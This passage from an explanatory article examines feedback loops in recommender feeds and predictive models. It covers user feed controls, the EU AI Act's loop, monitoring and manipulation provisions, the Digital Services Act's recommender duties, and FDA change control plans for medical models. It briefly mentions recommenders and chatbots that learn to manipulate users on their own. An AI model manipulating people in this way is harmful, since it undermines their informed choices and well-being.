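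This seems right for most conflicts, since a click can come from worry or curiosity as well as interest, while an instruction is much clearer. But a permanent instruction could keep shaping the feed after people have changed their minds. A reasonable compromise is to apply the instruction for a fixed period and then ask again, though the length of that period matters. On Threads, another Meta platform, a written request changes the feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). That is long enough for someone following a basketball game but too short for someone trying to break a habit.

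Asking users again also has a limit, because the assistant may already have changed what they would say, as it had with Alice and her diet in the earlier example. And no instruction helps people who never open the settings, so Trattner argues that controls can't replace safe defaults.

### Which legal duties reach effects on users

Most of these remedies are voluntary, and a company that profits from the loop may not use them. Several laws now address parts of the problem, but many of their requirements cover how a model performs or what a company discloses rather than how the model affects people.

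| Rule | Who must comply | What it addresses | Reaches effects on users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning | Biased outputs that affect later inputs | Only indirectly |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance and compliance after release | Partly |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone providing or using AI | Manipulation that causes significant harm | Yes |
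| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms | Explaining recommenders and how to adjust them | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | An option without profiling | Only for people who choose it |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Risks to society and users' well-being | Yes |
| US plans for pre-approved changes | Makers of medical devices who choose to submit one | Safety and effectiveness of updates | For patients, if the tests measure it |

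### The AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming feedback loops. It requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to address any such loops with suitable measures. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and some medical devices, but not ordinary social media feeds.

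The wording clearly covers a credit model that updates itself with each repayment. It may not cover a bank that trains a new model once a year and releases it as a separate version, although that bank would have the same feedback loop.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. According to the original text, reproduced on the legal website Springlex (2024), they must collect and analyse performance data and check that the system still complies with the Act. The Act's requirements for these systems include managing risks to health and fundamental rights, so monitoring can extend beyond accuracy. But tracking a model's error rate may not show whether the model has changed the people it judges, unless the provider's monitoring plan includes a comparison such as a holdout.

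Neither duty has been tested, because the start dates have been delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The guide lists no change to Article 15, but its list is incomplete, since it omits a change to Article 72. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The Commission could use the guidance to ask for evidence about feedback loops as well as accuracy.

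The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025 and covers recommenders and chatbots. It applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, so it can cover systems that learn to manipulate on their own. But it only bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A feed that gradually narrows someone's interests would probably not meet these conditions.

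### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies more directly to feeds. Trattner explains that Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Neither article gives people a general right to reset a feed. The Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects.

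Platforms have a reason to make the option without profiling hard to use. El Malki and colleagues cite figures showing that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day, and that a partly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make a feed without profiling easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed. The case, brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, was mainly about whether a person's choice lasts, a problem Trattner also raises.

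Switching permanently to a chronological feed may not undo the algorithm's earlier effects. The X experiment suggested that the chronological feed keeps showing people posts from accounts they started following while the algorithm was on.

Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including those from the design of their recommenders. These risks include harm to public debate and to users' physical and mental well-being. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as autoplay and its personalized recommender could harm users. This finding is not final, but it shows that regulators can use these articles to examine how a feed affects its users.

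### Medical models that change by a plan

In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device usually needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This discourages updates, even when drift has made a model less accurate. Since 2022, the law has allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they plan to make, how they will make and test each one, and what benefits and risks they expect. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without another submission.

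This is a good way to deal with drift from outside causes, because the company can respond quickly while the regulator still controls the method. But it could automate a feedback loop. The retrained readmission model described earlier, which stopped issuing alerts because the alerts had worked, would pass an accuracy test on the latest records. A plan that required only such a test would allow the update, and more patients would return to hospital. The plan would catch the problem only if it required an estimate of the risk without the extra care.
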